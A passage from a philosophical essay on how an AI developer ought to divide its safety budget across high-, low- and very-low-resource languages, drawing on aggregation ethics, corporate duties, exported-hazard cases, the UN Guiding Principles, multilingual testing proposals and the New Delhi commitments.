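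The philosopher Joe Horton has raised a more general objection, which Hart describes and rejects in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. On some versions of the view, two groups that lose in separate decisions can win when we combine the decisions. Suppose one person with a claim of 200 competes with one person with a claim of 150, and wins. In another decision, 1,000 people with claims of 9 compete with one person with a claim of 80, and win because 9 is more than a tenth of 80. If we put the winners on one side and the losers on the other, the claims of 9 don't count, because 9 is less than a tenth of 150. The former losers win by 230 to 200. A developer could therefore get opposite answers depending on whether it set its budget quarterly or annually. Hart denies that this is fatal to the view, but it would be awkward for anyone who had to defend the budget to the people left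 out.

If the developer compares outcomes instead, limited aggregation does not change the choice between languages. All the injuries are equally serious, so they are all relevant, and L still comes first. Limited aggregation would still let the developer reject the utilitarian idea that enough lost recipes could outweigh one person's grave injury.

### A floor with a limit on cost

Another reply is that people have a claim to the floor only if providing it doesn't take too many resources. Rights-based ethics offers some support for this. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) argues that an account of risk has to consider the rights of those who act as well as those of the people they endanger. Frick imagines a vaccine that won't work for some children, whom only a very expensive test could identify. Frick thinks we may give the vaccine without the test, because there are "justifiable limits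 on the resources" we must spend finding out about each child.

If each tranche costs $1 million, the first prevents serious harms at about $2,200 each in L, $2,500 in S and $250,000 in T. Under a limit of $50,000 per harm prevented, the developer would have to meet the floor in S but not in T. That seems sensible, but a user in T, who loses her claim only because few people speak her language, could point out that she faces the same danger as a user in S and would gain just as much.

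The developer might answer that there is a limit to what it must spend to meet any claim. But if its safety budget is fixed, the money it saves in T prevents injuries elsewhere, so the limit is a way of counting those injuries. Frick's appeal to total well-being in the mining case does much the same. Counting injuries is probably unavoidable, because a floor set without regard to numbers would let 4 people's injuries outweigh 450 equally bad ones, and few people who believe in rights would accept that.

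Cost may override the claim of people in T without removing it. Hansson distinguishes overriding a right from cancelling it, and an overridden right can still leave something owed. For example, the developer might have to make the $2,000 repair and reconsider T whenever a cheaper method appeared. Under a purely utilitarian budget, it would do these things only if they were the best use of the money.

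### Warning people or restricting the service

The developer can also meet the floor without making the model safer. Suppose half the serious harms in T come from answers about medicines. If the model stopped answering such questions in T, the risk would fall to 40 in a million at almost no cost to the developer. Withdrawing the product from T would reduce the risk to zero.

Either would satisfy a right against risk, but people in T might be worse off, because they would lose good answers along with bad ones. Hansson's rule helps here because its test is whether the whole arrangement works to their advantage. If the average user in T gains more from the chatbot than she loses from a risk of 80 in a million, withdrawing it in the name of her rights would be perverse. Whether a company may fairly leave a market is a separate question.

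To be useful, the kind of warning that Yong and colleagues suggest would have to be in her own language and say which kinds of answer are unreliable. She could then keep using the chatbot for letters and homework, and check a dose with a pharmacist if there was one nearby. The warning would let her make an informed choice, but it would not give her a safe source of medical advice or help people harmed by someone else's use of the chatbot.

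## What does a company owe people in markets that earn it little?

An executive could agree that people in S and T deserve better protection and still deny that the company has to provide it. The executive might argue that governments owe their citizens a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, but a business owes its customers only what it promised them and what local law requires. Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, found a similar attitude among companies that export hazardous technology and called it the isolationist strategy. Local law may require very little of an AI developer.

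### Is distributive justice only for governments?

Thomas Nagel defended a version of the executive's view in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He thinks citizens can demand that their state justify large inequalities among them because it forces them to obey laws that it makes in their name. People who merely trade with one another can't make that demand. He thinks our duties to foreigners are more basic, such as respecting their right to bodily inviolability and relieving extreme need. Few theorists deny such humanitarian duties, as Kok-Chor Tan remarked in a passage that Hunt quotes. Rawls had reached a similar conclusion in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he rejected a worldwide difference principle in favour of a limited duty to help societies that can't yet sustain decent institutions.

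On Nagel's view, a user in S can't complain merely because people in L have a safer product. She can complain if the product injures her, since her right to bodily safety doesn't depend on sharing a government with anyone. The view is hard to apply to a budget divided by language, because people who speak the same language may live under different governments. A Somali speaker in Seattle lives under the same government as her English-speaking neighbours, but gets the same Somali chatbot as someone in Mogadishu.

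Cosmopolitans think justice extends across borders. Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that trade and investment already join countries in one scheme of cooperation, so the difference principle should apply to the whole world. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Thomas Pogge relied on the less controversial duty not to harm. He argued that rich countries impose international rules that foreseeably keep people poor, so they are harming those people and not just failing to help them.

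Both arguments are mainly about institutions, so neither settles how a company should divide its budget. Beitz's argument might support an international tax on AI developers to fund work in low-resource languages. Pogge's would count against a developer that lobbied to stop foreign users from suing it, but not against one that only offered a chatbot that writes poor Amharic, because that doesn't impose an international rule on anyone.

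Joseph Heath argues that companies have demanding duties, but he leaves distributive justice to the state. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that society lets companies pursue profit because competition usually makes markets efficient. He concludes that companies shouldn't profit from the conditions that make markets fail, such as customers' ignorance of a defect or costs that fall on outsiders.

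Heath's standard could require a developer to protect S. If a tranche costs $1 million, it costs 10 cents for each user there and cuts her risk of serious harm that year by 40 in a million. She would pay the 10 cents if avoiding a serious harm was worth more than $2,500 to her, as it probably would be even on an income of $3,000. If the developer leaves out the protection because users can't tell it's missing, it is profiting from their ignorance. In T the same protection costs $10 a user, or $250,000 for each harm prevented. An informed user there might well prefer to keep her $10, so the standard would require the developer to be honest with her but probably not to fund the tranche.

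### Harming people and failing to help them

Most people think the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help. A developer that has never offered its model in Twi has, at worst, failed to help Twi speakers. But if it offers the model in Twi and a mother gives her child the wrong dose of a medicine because of the model's answer, the developer has contributed to an injury.

The difference affects whether a company can use cost as an excuse. Donaldson (1989), in *Moral Minimums for Multinationals*, holds that something is a genuine right only if everybody can afford to honour it in ordinary circumstances. A right to kidney dialysis for everyone in the world who needs it would probably fail this test. But Donaldson counts merely refraining from violating a right as always affordable, and thinks a company may have to honour a right even if doing so bankrupts it. By this standard, a developer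 could say that a safe model for T was too expensive to build. It couldn't use the same excuse for injuring people there, because it could stop offering the model and lose only $100,000 a year.

The developer chose to release the product, and the safety work was part of releasing it responsibly. If the developer replies that it hasn't done anything to people in S or T, and has only left some safety work undone, that is a poor description of what happened. An electrician who leaves a live wire bare in someone's kitchen has likewise done more than fail to provide insulation.

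A company's responsibility is less clear when another person's decision comes between the model and the harm, as when a scammer uses the model to write a message. Ordinary users also usually decide whether to act on an answer. That decision matters less for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) points out that chatbots mostly affect the world through human agents, while AI agents can affect it directly. If an agent misreads an instruction in Hausa and sends a payment to the wrong person, the user may have had no chance to stop it.

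### Exported hazards

Henry Shue applied the duty not to harm to multinational companies in "Exporting Hazards" (1981). The typical case was asbestos. Rather than install cleaner technology to meet American workplace standards, some companies moved production to Mexico. One Pennsylvania firm, Amatex, closed its asbestos plants in the United States and opened two just across the border, where, according to Shrader-Frechette, workers had no respirators and nobody told them about the danger. With one unstated step added, the argument that Shrader-Frechette attributes to Shue runs as follows:

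1. The exported technology does serious physical damage to people abroad.
2. The company could prevent the damage, but doesn't because prevention would raise its costs.
3. No institution has the right to inflict harm in order to hold down its production costs.
4. The governments of poor countries can't be expected to impose strict standards alone, because they are competing with one another for foreign investment.

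The company must therefore stop exporting the hazard, whether or not the host government tells it to.

Shue described the damage to asbestos workers as physical, life-threatening, irreversible and highly probable. It was also harder to detect than it had to be, because poor workers seldom saw a doctor, and harder to predict than it had to be, because they lacked information that their employer might have. Some of this also applies to harm from a chatbot that gives medical advice in a language it handles badly. A wrong dose can kill, and the patient may have no way to check it. But serious harm is much less likely. According to Shrader-Frechette, between 30% and 40% of a million current and former asbestos workers in the United States would probably die of cancer caused by their work. In the running example, about 0.4% of users in S would suffer a serious harm over fifty years.

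The claim about costs also fits the developer less well than Amatex. A company that moves a plant to avoid paying for respirators keeps the savings. If a developer's safety budget is fixed, the money it doesn't spend on S protects people in L. Shue's argument is therefore a better objection to the size of the budget than to how the developer divides it. A developer that earns $1.8 billion a year in L and refuses to spend another $1 million on S is holding down its costs at the expense of people in S, but that isn't true of one that has spent all it reasonably can and has to choose between S and L.

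Shrader-Frechette sympathises with Shue's aim but objects that the ban on inflicting harm is too strict if harm includes a higher probability of injury. American regulators routinely permit such risks to save money. They typically require safer technology only when a hazard raises the public's yearly chance of death by more than one in a million, and they let workers face about ten times that increase. The risk in L is already 10 serious harms per million users a year, so an absolute ban might remove the chatbot from L as well.

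A weaker principle would avoid this result: a company may not save money by exposing people abroad to a risk that it would not accept for customers at home. If the developer would delay a release after finding a risk of 80 in a million in L, it would have to explain why it released the same model at that risk in S.

Shrader-Frechette also doubts that companies should carry more of the responsibility than host governments. She argues that citizens pay taxes to their government and are owed protection in return, and that a government might stop regulating if everyone thought safety was the company's job. But a company's duty doesn't have to replace the government's. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who is responsible for AI risks. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and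 to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A survey of opinion can't settle the moral question, but it shows that people who work on these risks see no need to choose between companies and governments.

A more practical objection is that a company that pays for safety when less scrupulous rivals don't may lose business to them, and morality doesn't usually require companies to ruin themselves. This objection is weak in the running example, where the tranche in S would cost less than 0.1 per cent of the developer's revenue. It would be stronger if the developer owed a tranche to each of a thousand languages like T, which would take more than half of its revenue.

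After the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, leading corporations announced that they applied uniform worker and environmental protection worldwide, though such a standard is harder to meet than to announce (Castleman, 2016, *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*). Castleman also wants corporations to take responsibility for their separate suppliers, contractors, distributors and licensees. An AI developer would face a similar demand over the local companies that build products on its model.

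### Is a less safe model better than none?

The developer's strongest defence is that people in S are better off with the chatbot than without it, and nobody forces them to use it. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer set out the reasoning, now usually called the nonworseness claim, in 1999, though he rejected it himself. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, quotes the original. Applied to a chatbot, the non-worseness argument is:

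1. The developer has a right not to offer its model in S at all.
2. People in S are better off with the less safe model than with no model.
3. They choose freely to use it.
4. If a company may refuse to deal with people, it can't be seriously wrong for it to deal with them on terms that they accept and that leave them better off.

Offering the less safe model in S is therefore not seriously wrong.

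The argument has force because it would be strange to condemn a developer that helps people in S a good deal but not a rival that offers them nothing. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski makes this point about sweatshops, which pay badly but often better than the alternatives. If employing people creates a duty to pay them more, the factory owner is required to do more for the workers than everyone who never offered them a job.

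Faraci replies that a transaction can benefit both sides and still be unfair. In his example, Owner offers Employee a job that pays too little to live on. Owner could pay more and still profit, but Employee accepts because he has no better option. Employee is better off with the job, but he can still complain that Owner used his desperation to keep nearly all of the gains. The developer is in a similar position to Owner in S, where it earns $10 million a year and could halve the risk for $1 million. In T, the tranche costs ten times what the developer earns there in a year, so it isn't keeping a large gain and the charge of unfairness is weaker.

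*Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* (2019) accepts the nonworseness claim but disputes the company's right to stay away. If multinationals already have duties to the global poor because of structural injustice, a company that offers them nothing may also be acting wrongly. A developer then couldn't defend an unsafe product in S by comparing it with no product. This reply depends on companies having such duties, which Nagel and Heath would deny.

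#### Risks that nobody disclosed

Even someone who accepts the non-worseness argument should not apply it where users don't know the risk. Users seldom can know it, because developers publish so little about how safe their models are in each language. Shrader-Frechette holds that people consent to a risk only if they know how severe and how probable the harm is, and then choose freely.

Notifying governments about dangerous products is not enough. The Multinational Monitor (1984) reported that half a dozen American laws required exporters of banned or restricted products to notify the importing country or get its consent, but called such measures only a partial answer for developing countries. A similar rule would probably not cover a chatbot, because it would apply only to products restricted at home, and a model that is dangerous in Tigrinya may be acceptable in English.

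Shrader-Frechette also doubts that people choose freely when they have no alternative, as with a farm worker who must spray pesticide or lose his job. But having no alternative doesn't by itself rule out consent, since a patient whose only hope is a risky operation can still consent to it. The surgeon can't make the operation safer, whereas the farmer can provide a mask. If the developer could cheaply offer people in S a safer model, their acceptance of the present one shows only that it is better than nothing.

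#### People who never chose

Faraci stipulates that the arrangement in the example harms no third parties, but a chatbot does harm some. If 200 of the 800 serious harms in S happen to people who never chose to use the chatbot, such as scam victims and patients given mistranslated instructions, the non-worseness argument could excuse at most the other 600.

Perhaps most non-users benefit as well, since, as the developer might say, a nurse with a chatbot gives better care. But the harms may fall on different people from the benefits, as they did with pesticides. An executive of Velsicol, a chemical company, defended exports of a pesticide that the United States had banned by saying, "We see nothing wrong with helping the hungry world eat." But Shrader-Frechette points out that 50% to 70% of the pesticides used in developing countries went on export crops, so the labourers exposed to them seldom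 ate the food.

#### What happens if the company leaves

Withdrawing the model could make people less safe. Suppose the developer left S, and half of its 10 million users moved to a rival model with a risk of 200 in a million. Serious harms would rise from 800 to 1,000 a year, and the other half would lose whatever good advice they had been getting.

Faraci therefore separates what the company should do from what others should do about it. Owner may be wrong to pay so little, but if any attempt to stop him would make him withdraw the job, other people should leave the arrangement alone. A regulator in S could likewise think the developer was acting wrongly and still decide not to ban the product. The developer can't justify its own conduct by citing the risk of withdrawal, because it decides whether to withdraw.

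The regulator should also ask whether the company would leave. Suppose a law required the developer to fund a tranche or withdraw. In S it would pay $1 million to keep $10 million a year, so it would probably stay, and the law would prevent 400 serious harms a year. In T it would have to pay $1 million to keep $100,000 a year, so it would probably withdraw, which could leave people there without a chatbot.

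A company could also do harm by leaving a market. If a clinic in T lets its interpreter go because the chatbot is free, and the company later withdraws, patients could be worse off than if the product had never existed, because the clinic would have kept using an interpreter. A developer that isn't sure it will keep supporting a language therefore has a reason to say so before people come to depend on the product.

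### The most severe harms first

The UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set a standard for companies without settling what distributive justice requires. They create no new legal obligations, but they have extensive support from businesses, governments and civil society, according to *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, a guide from the UN human rights office. Under the principles, companies should avoid infringing people's human rights and deal with any harm they are involved in. This responsibility is the same wherever a company operates, and doesn't depend on whether the local government meets its own human rights obligations. It covers omissions as well as actions, so a developer couldn't avoid responsibility by saying it had merely not tested a language.

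Under Principle 24, companies that can't deal with every harm at once should start with those that are "most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". They should judge severity by "scale, scope and irremediable character", according to the commentary to Principle 14. Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and a harm is irremediable if nothing can restore its victims to roughly the position they were in before.

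These criteria don't settle where the first tranche should go. All serious harms in the running example are equally grave, so scale gives no reason to prefer any language. Scope slightly favours L, where 900 people a year suffer a serious harm, compared with 800 in S. Remediability favours S if its hospitals and courts are less able to remedy harm. The UN text has no formula for combining the criteria, and a developer could defend either choice. It also gives no method for comparing a grave but very unlikely harm, such as a biological attack, with a less grave one that happens every day.

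The Guiding Principles are clearer about which reasons don't count. Revenue is not among the criteria, and a company assessing risks has to look beyond the risks to itself. It also can't offset a failure to respect human rights by promoting them in some other way. For example, a developer could not make up for dangerous medical answers in S by paying for schools there.

Principle 24 also sets the order in which companies should address harms, but they should still address all of them eventually and budget enough to do so. People in T might have to wait, but a developer that followed the Guiding Principles couldn't use their small number as a reason to leave them out of its plans forever. In the meantime, it should give them a way to complain that they know about and can use, which for most of them rules out an English web form.

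A company has to know about a harm before it can rank it. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should assess human rights risks before it enters a market or launches a product, consulting the people it may affect and allowing for language barriers. AI companies seem to fall some way short of this. Popken and Raman interviewed staff at several of them and found that most assessments of human rights risks happen only when a company builds a model into a product, if they happen at all. None of the companies reported evaluating harms in many countries at once. Without such a comparison, a developer can't tell whether its most severe harms are in the markets it already watches.

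## How could a safety budget be divided in practice?

No large developer seems to have published a rule for dividing its safety budget by language. The closest thing is the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on multilingual testing. It covers only two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and help with advanced cyberattacks.

### Tiers of testing

The world has more than 7,000 languages, too many for any developer to test in depth, so the Forum suggests sorting them into tiers. High-priority languages would get full testing, a second group would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would get a "minimum safety floor" and some targeted research. The Forum wants broader coverage for jailbreaks and other deliberate attacks, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary customers use.

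The scheme mixes moral views. Giving priority to languages with many speakers, or to places where dangerous groups operate, is roughly utilitarian, because testing there might prevent the most harm. The floor looks more like a rights-based minimum. It would ensure that people in T get at least something, which a utilitarian budget can't guarantee. Broad coverage of attacks would make sense to a utilitarian and to a developer that cared only about its home market.

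The Forum names five criteria for the top tier: speaker population, the presence of risk actors, diversity of language families, diversity of scripts, and resource availability. It doesn't rank them. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, but most people write it in the Latin alphabet, and it belongs to the same large language family as Arabic. Georgian has about 4 million speakers, its own script and a small language family. A developer would put Hausa ahead of Georgian if it gave the most weight to speaker population, but not if it gave the most weight to diversity. The diversity criteria may help a developer learn how far its safety training carries over to unfamiliar languages, but they have little to do with who is in danger.

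Resource availability is the most awkward of the five. It is a sensible practical constraint, because a manager can't run a thorough test without annotators. But using it to set priorities favours languages that already have data and people, and S would lose its place because of past neglect. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum lists "low-resource status" among the things that should guide coverage, presumably as a reason for more attention. A shortage of data could therefore either raise or lower a language's priority.

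The floor also needs a definition. If it only requires running a test, a developer could find that its model answers a third of dangerous requests in T, change nothing, and still meet the floor. If it requires a result, someone has to choose that result and run enough tests to show that the model meets it. When a model responds safely to all 50 harmful requests in a test, its true unsafe response rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 requests without an unsafe response.

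There may be a cheaper way to screen languages that nobody tests now. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) proposes using the quality of a model's translations as a rough guide to how well it handles a language. This could show a developer where the model is likely to garble a medicine's name. It gives little information about whether the model would help someone build a weapon, and it is skewed towards standard written language rather than the way many people type.

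Extending the tiers to everyday harms would require different criteria. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Forum wants to measure uplift, or how much the model adds to what a user could do without it. That measure suits cases like someone planning a poisoning, but it is the wrong one for a suicidal teenager. None of the five criteria covers how heavily people rely on the model or whether anyone nearby can correct its mistakes.

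### Scoring vulnerability

Mukherjee and Mathew's February 2026 proposal centres on those considerations. It is about content moderation on online platforms, but a chatbot developer could use the same method. Under what they call a capabilities approach, a company should judge an investment by what it enables people to do, such as finding reliable information, rather than by how much the company spent.

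The economist Amartya Sen introduced the idea of capabilities in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, partly because people need different amounts of a resource to achieve the same thing. A wheelchair user may need more money than other people to get around. Similarly, the same safety training protects people better in some languages than in others. The capabilities approach also treats needless refusals as a loss.

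To decide which communities come first, Mukherjee and Mathew suggest a formula:

R = f(Vulnerability, Service Impact)

A community's risk score, R, combines vulnerability and service impact. Vulnerability covers conflict, social instability and a large number of young users. Service impact covers how much people rely on the platform and how badly its AI currently works for them. Mukherjee and Mathew don't specify f, the rule for combining the two inputs, although the score depends heavily on it.

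Three hypothetical communities can serve as an example, each scored from 1 to 10 on both inputs. A is at war, but few people there use the product. B is fairly unstable and fairly dependent on it. C is peaceful and relies heavily on a product that works badly.

| Community | Vulnerability (V) | Service impact (I) | V + I | V × I | V + 2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 12 | 27 | 15 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 | 16 |
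| C | 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 18 |

A comes first if the developer adds the scores, B if it multiplies them, and C if it adds them but counts service impact double. Scoring vulnerability out of 5 instead of 10 would produce the same ranking as counting service impact double. The sums for A, B and C would be 7.5, 8 and 9, so this seemingly clerical choice would move C from last place to first.

Multiplying the scores avoids that problem, because halving every vulnerability score leaves the order unchanged. It also makes sense if people get hurt only where they are both vulnerable and badly served. But a single point can still change the order. If an assessor gave A a 4 for service impact instead of a 3, its score would be 36 and it would overtake B. Two careful assessors could easily differ by one point on how much a population at war relies on a chatbot.

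Like prioritarianism, the formula gives more weight to people in bad circumstances, but a prioritarian would also consider how many people an investment would help and by how much. R includes neither. S and T would get the same score if their people live in similar conditions, although a tranche in S would prevent a hundred times as many serious harms. Mukherjee and Mathew account for population in a separate rule, under which languages with few digital resources and a medium or large number of speakers should automatically qualify for investment. S would probably qualify, but T probably wouldn't.

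They expect the communities with high scores on both inputs to gain the most from investment. That may often be true, but great need doesn't guarantee a large gain, particularly if the model was trained on too little data in a community's language for safety training to work well. The score seems more useful for deciding where to look first than how much to spend.

The score would also be a poor measure of progress on its own. Mukherjee and Mathew suggest tracking the percentage by which each community's score falls, but reliance is one of the inputs, so the score would also fall if people stopped using the product.

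Their stated goal is egalitarian: a villager in South East Asia should be as safe on a platform as a user in New York. One of their measures divides a moderation system's F1 score in a given language by its F1 score in English. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are harmful with the share of harmful posts that the system flags. If the scores are 0.60 and 0.90, the ratio is 0.67. If the English score drops to 0.80, the ratio rises to 0.75, but nobody is better off. Publishing both scores along with the ratio would expose such levelling down.

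### What companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi, India's IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced voluntary pledges by AI companies. IndiaAI's official list of results, *Key Outcomes*, calls them the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One pledge is to publish anonymised information about how people use AI. The other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", is about making sure that AI is effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", as quoted in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026). According to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, companies will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages.

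*The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The list does not include xAI or DeepSeek. Varsha Radhakrishnan puts the number of signatories at 13 in *India AI Summit*, written for the Indian think tank CPPR.

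The pledge is about effectiveness, so a company could honour it without doing any safety work, just by adding tests of general knowledge, which Anthropic already runs in far more languages than its safety tests. The pledge also doesn't commit a company to any particular view of justice. A company could keep it by working on the languages with the most customers or on those whose speakers are in the most danger.

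By early December 2026 no company seemed to have published a progress report on multilingual evaluation, though this doesn't breach the pledge. The Asia Group expects companies to report through a framework that the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) describes as a voluntary structure for disclosing how organisations manage AI risks. The OECD was still revising the framework in March. The pledge on usage data has a deadline, the next summit in Geneva in 2027, but The Asia Group mentions none for the pledge on multilingual evaluation.

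In related work, Anthropic announced locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, around the time of the summit. Then, on 21 September, 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation, adopted a shared five-year goal. They want an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages to be able to use AI in their own language and voice, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). They promise open data and benchmarks to track progress, and will spend the coming year working out how to govern the effort.

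If they succeed, many people will get help they can't get now, but more people will also be exposed to whatever risk remains. In the running example, if the number of users in S doubled before the developer did any more safety work there, serious harms would rise from 800 to 1,600 a year. The coalition promises to reach people safely, but its headline goal is about access.

People who wanted something like the New Delhi pledge have had mixed reactions to it. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call it a massive step forward but fear it could become a "box-checking exercise" without more money, research and independent testing. Radhakrishnan describes the commitments as "pledges, not contracts", and adds that civil society had no platform at the summit comparable to those for chief executives and heads of state.

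These complaints are fair, though a binding rule was probably not achievable. The United States, where most of the largest signatories are based, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. Critics can still hold companies to a vague promise, provided that someone eventually asks for the results.

### Who decides what to test

Bhatia and colleagues use tuberculosis to explain why local people should help design the tests. The disease is common in India and much rarer in most of the West, so health questions translated from English may not cover what Indian patients ask. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project created a set of tests called Samiksha with Indian community health workers, who knew which terms people use and how long they want an answer to be. The Frontier Model Forum describes a Singaporean exercise in which more than 350 participants across nine Asian countries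 got language models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

A group can help with a test without controlling it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and the three joint exercises that an international network of government safety institutes has published. For each, they asked who designed the evaluation and who controlled the computing, data, money and model access it needed.

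Kenya's institute annotated Swahili answers in one of the joint exercises and wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the next. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in either, and the institutes in charge set the scoring rules. The automated grader in the second exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Staff in Kenya were well placed to notice errors in Swahili but had little say over the grader.

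National income doesn't fully explain who ran the models, because there is no record of Canada running one either. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. They also point out that control of resources and independence are linked partly by definition, because they count being able to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their evidence better supports the narrower finding that control over the design alone did not give African researchers more than partial independence in any of the 12 projects.

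Who has control can affect which risks get attention. Kenya's tasks were about fraud and phishing, which hurt people every day. A developer worried mainly about attacks on its home market would rather pay for tests for weapons risks.

Participation can also shift the burden of safety work onto the people the product endangers. SAfriSenti, a South African project, was one of only two in the study whose African researchers had a high degree of independence, but it had no outside funding and relied on volunteer annotators. Suppose our developer asked 500 volunteers in S to spend 40 hours each looking for harmful answers. At $1.50 an hour, roughly what someone on $3,000 a year earns, their 20,000 hours would be worth $30,000. That is 0.3% of the developer's yearly revenue in S, so the developer could easily afford to pay them. Even with pay, the testers would spend a working week reading about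 suicide and violence, and a developer should plan for that burden.

Paying testers doesn't give them authority. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants in joint exercises get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and have the right to publish their findings. These terms are more realistic for tests on scams or medical advice than for tests on weapons. The Forum warns that export controls may restrict who can see a test question about weapons, which could exclude the native speakers a developer needs.

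Full participation would not settle the choice between S and T either. People in each community can explain what endangers them, but both communities have reason to ask for this part of the budget, and the users of a language with only 100,000 users may have no organisation to represent them.

### Pooling the money

A common fund could solve the free-rider problem. If the four developers in the earlier example split the $3 million cost of tests and training examples in S, each would pay $750,000 for something worth $1 million to it. If one refused, the other three would each have to pay $1 million and would only break even, so the deal probably has to take effect only if all four join.

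Existing funds are looser than that. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, the Gates Foundation, the Masakhane African Languages Hub and Google.org launched LINGUA Africa, an open call for projects on African languages. The selected projects include a tutor in Kinyarwanda for community health workers and an open collection of speech and text in Krio, the common language of Sierra Leone. These projects mostly supply language data, which safety work needs but which doesn't make a model safe by itself. The Trusted AI Commons, which also came out of the New Delhi summit, is closer to a shared safety budget. It is meant to be a repository of voluntarily contributed benchmarks, red-teaming methods and auditing tools, and 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed it by February 2026.

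When charities pay for the work, developers get safer products at somebody else's expense. Developers' own contributions may also keep evaluators dependent on them. In May 2026, Dastin reported for Reuters on a four-year programme in which the Gates Foundation would provide grants, programme design and expertise, while Anthropic's half would consist of staff support and credits for using Claude. Credits are useful, but they run out, and a researcher who needs more has a reason to soften criticism of the developer. All 12 projects in Adan and colleagues' study ran on time-limited resources, so none had secure means to keep testing as new models came out.

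Orembo's proposal for a permanent regional institute under the African Union is appealing partly because the institute could keep its staff and equipment between projects. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argues that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world. The joint exercises give that worry some support, since the network tested models in Telugu and Hindi but had no Indian member.

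A well-funded government can help its neighbours, as Singapore has. It led the network's multilingual exercise, and its SEA-LION project supports 13 regional languages, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). Poorer countries would find this harder, and their taxpayers would pay to check the products of much richer companies. A fee on developers could cover the cost instead, as long as the institute decided how to spend the money.

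### What an outsider could check

A developer could start by listing the languages in which people use its model and stating whether anyone has tested its safety in each. An Amharic speaker would learn more from a plain "not tested" than from most current system cards. Usage figures would also help, and companies could provide them under the other New Delhi pledge if they broke the figures down by language.

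Coverage can still mislead. In the running example, a developer that tested only in L could truthfully report that it had tested in the language of 90% of its users, even though the other 10% suffer 47% of the serious harms.

For each language it tests, the developer could publish the number of requests, the unsafe response rate and the rate of over-refusal. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language, harm category and testing method, along with how often graders disagreed, instead of one overall score. These disagreement rates matter most in languages where nobody has checked the automated graders. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on such graders, and at least half of the languages were low-resource in only 8 of them. Six of those 8 focused on South Asia, so a score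 in Hausa or Quechua may come from a grader that nobody has compared with native speakers.

A worst-language score is easy to understand but can mislead when the samples are small. Suppose a model's true unsafe response rate is 5% in each of 40 languages, and the developer tests 100 requests in each. About two times in three, at least one language will show a rate of 10% or more by chance. A developer that spent the next part of its budget on the worst performer would then be responding to random variation. Retesting the worst few languages with fresh requests would mostly prevent this. Fixing the list of languages in advance would stop a developer from improving its worst score by dropping a language.

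Publishing all the results would create a danger, because attackers could use a table of unsafe response rates for weapons requests to choose which language to try. They can find this out with a translation program, but the table would make it easier. Developers could publish results by language for medical advice, self-harm and fraud, and give the weapons results to government institutes, which could confirm that the tests took place.

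Outsiders should also be able to run their own tests. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to promise not to threaten good-faith researchers with legal action, and they object to companies selecting their own evaluators. They also want companies to tell the communities that helped with testing what has improved and by how much.

Some checks don't need the company's cooperation. Mukherjee and Mathew suggest comparing how often appeals against deleted posts succeed in different languages. A journalist could report the same dangerous chatbot answer in English and in Hausa, then compare how long the company takes to reply, which language it replies in, and whether the chatbot still gives that answer a month later.
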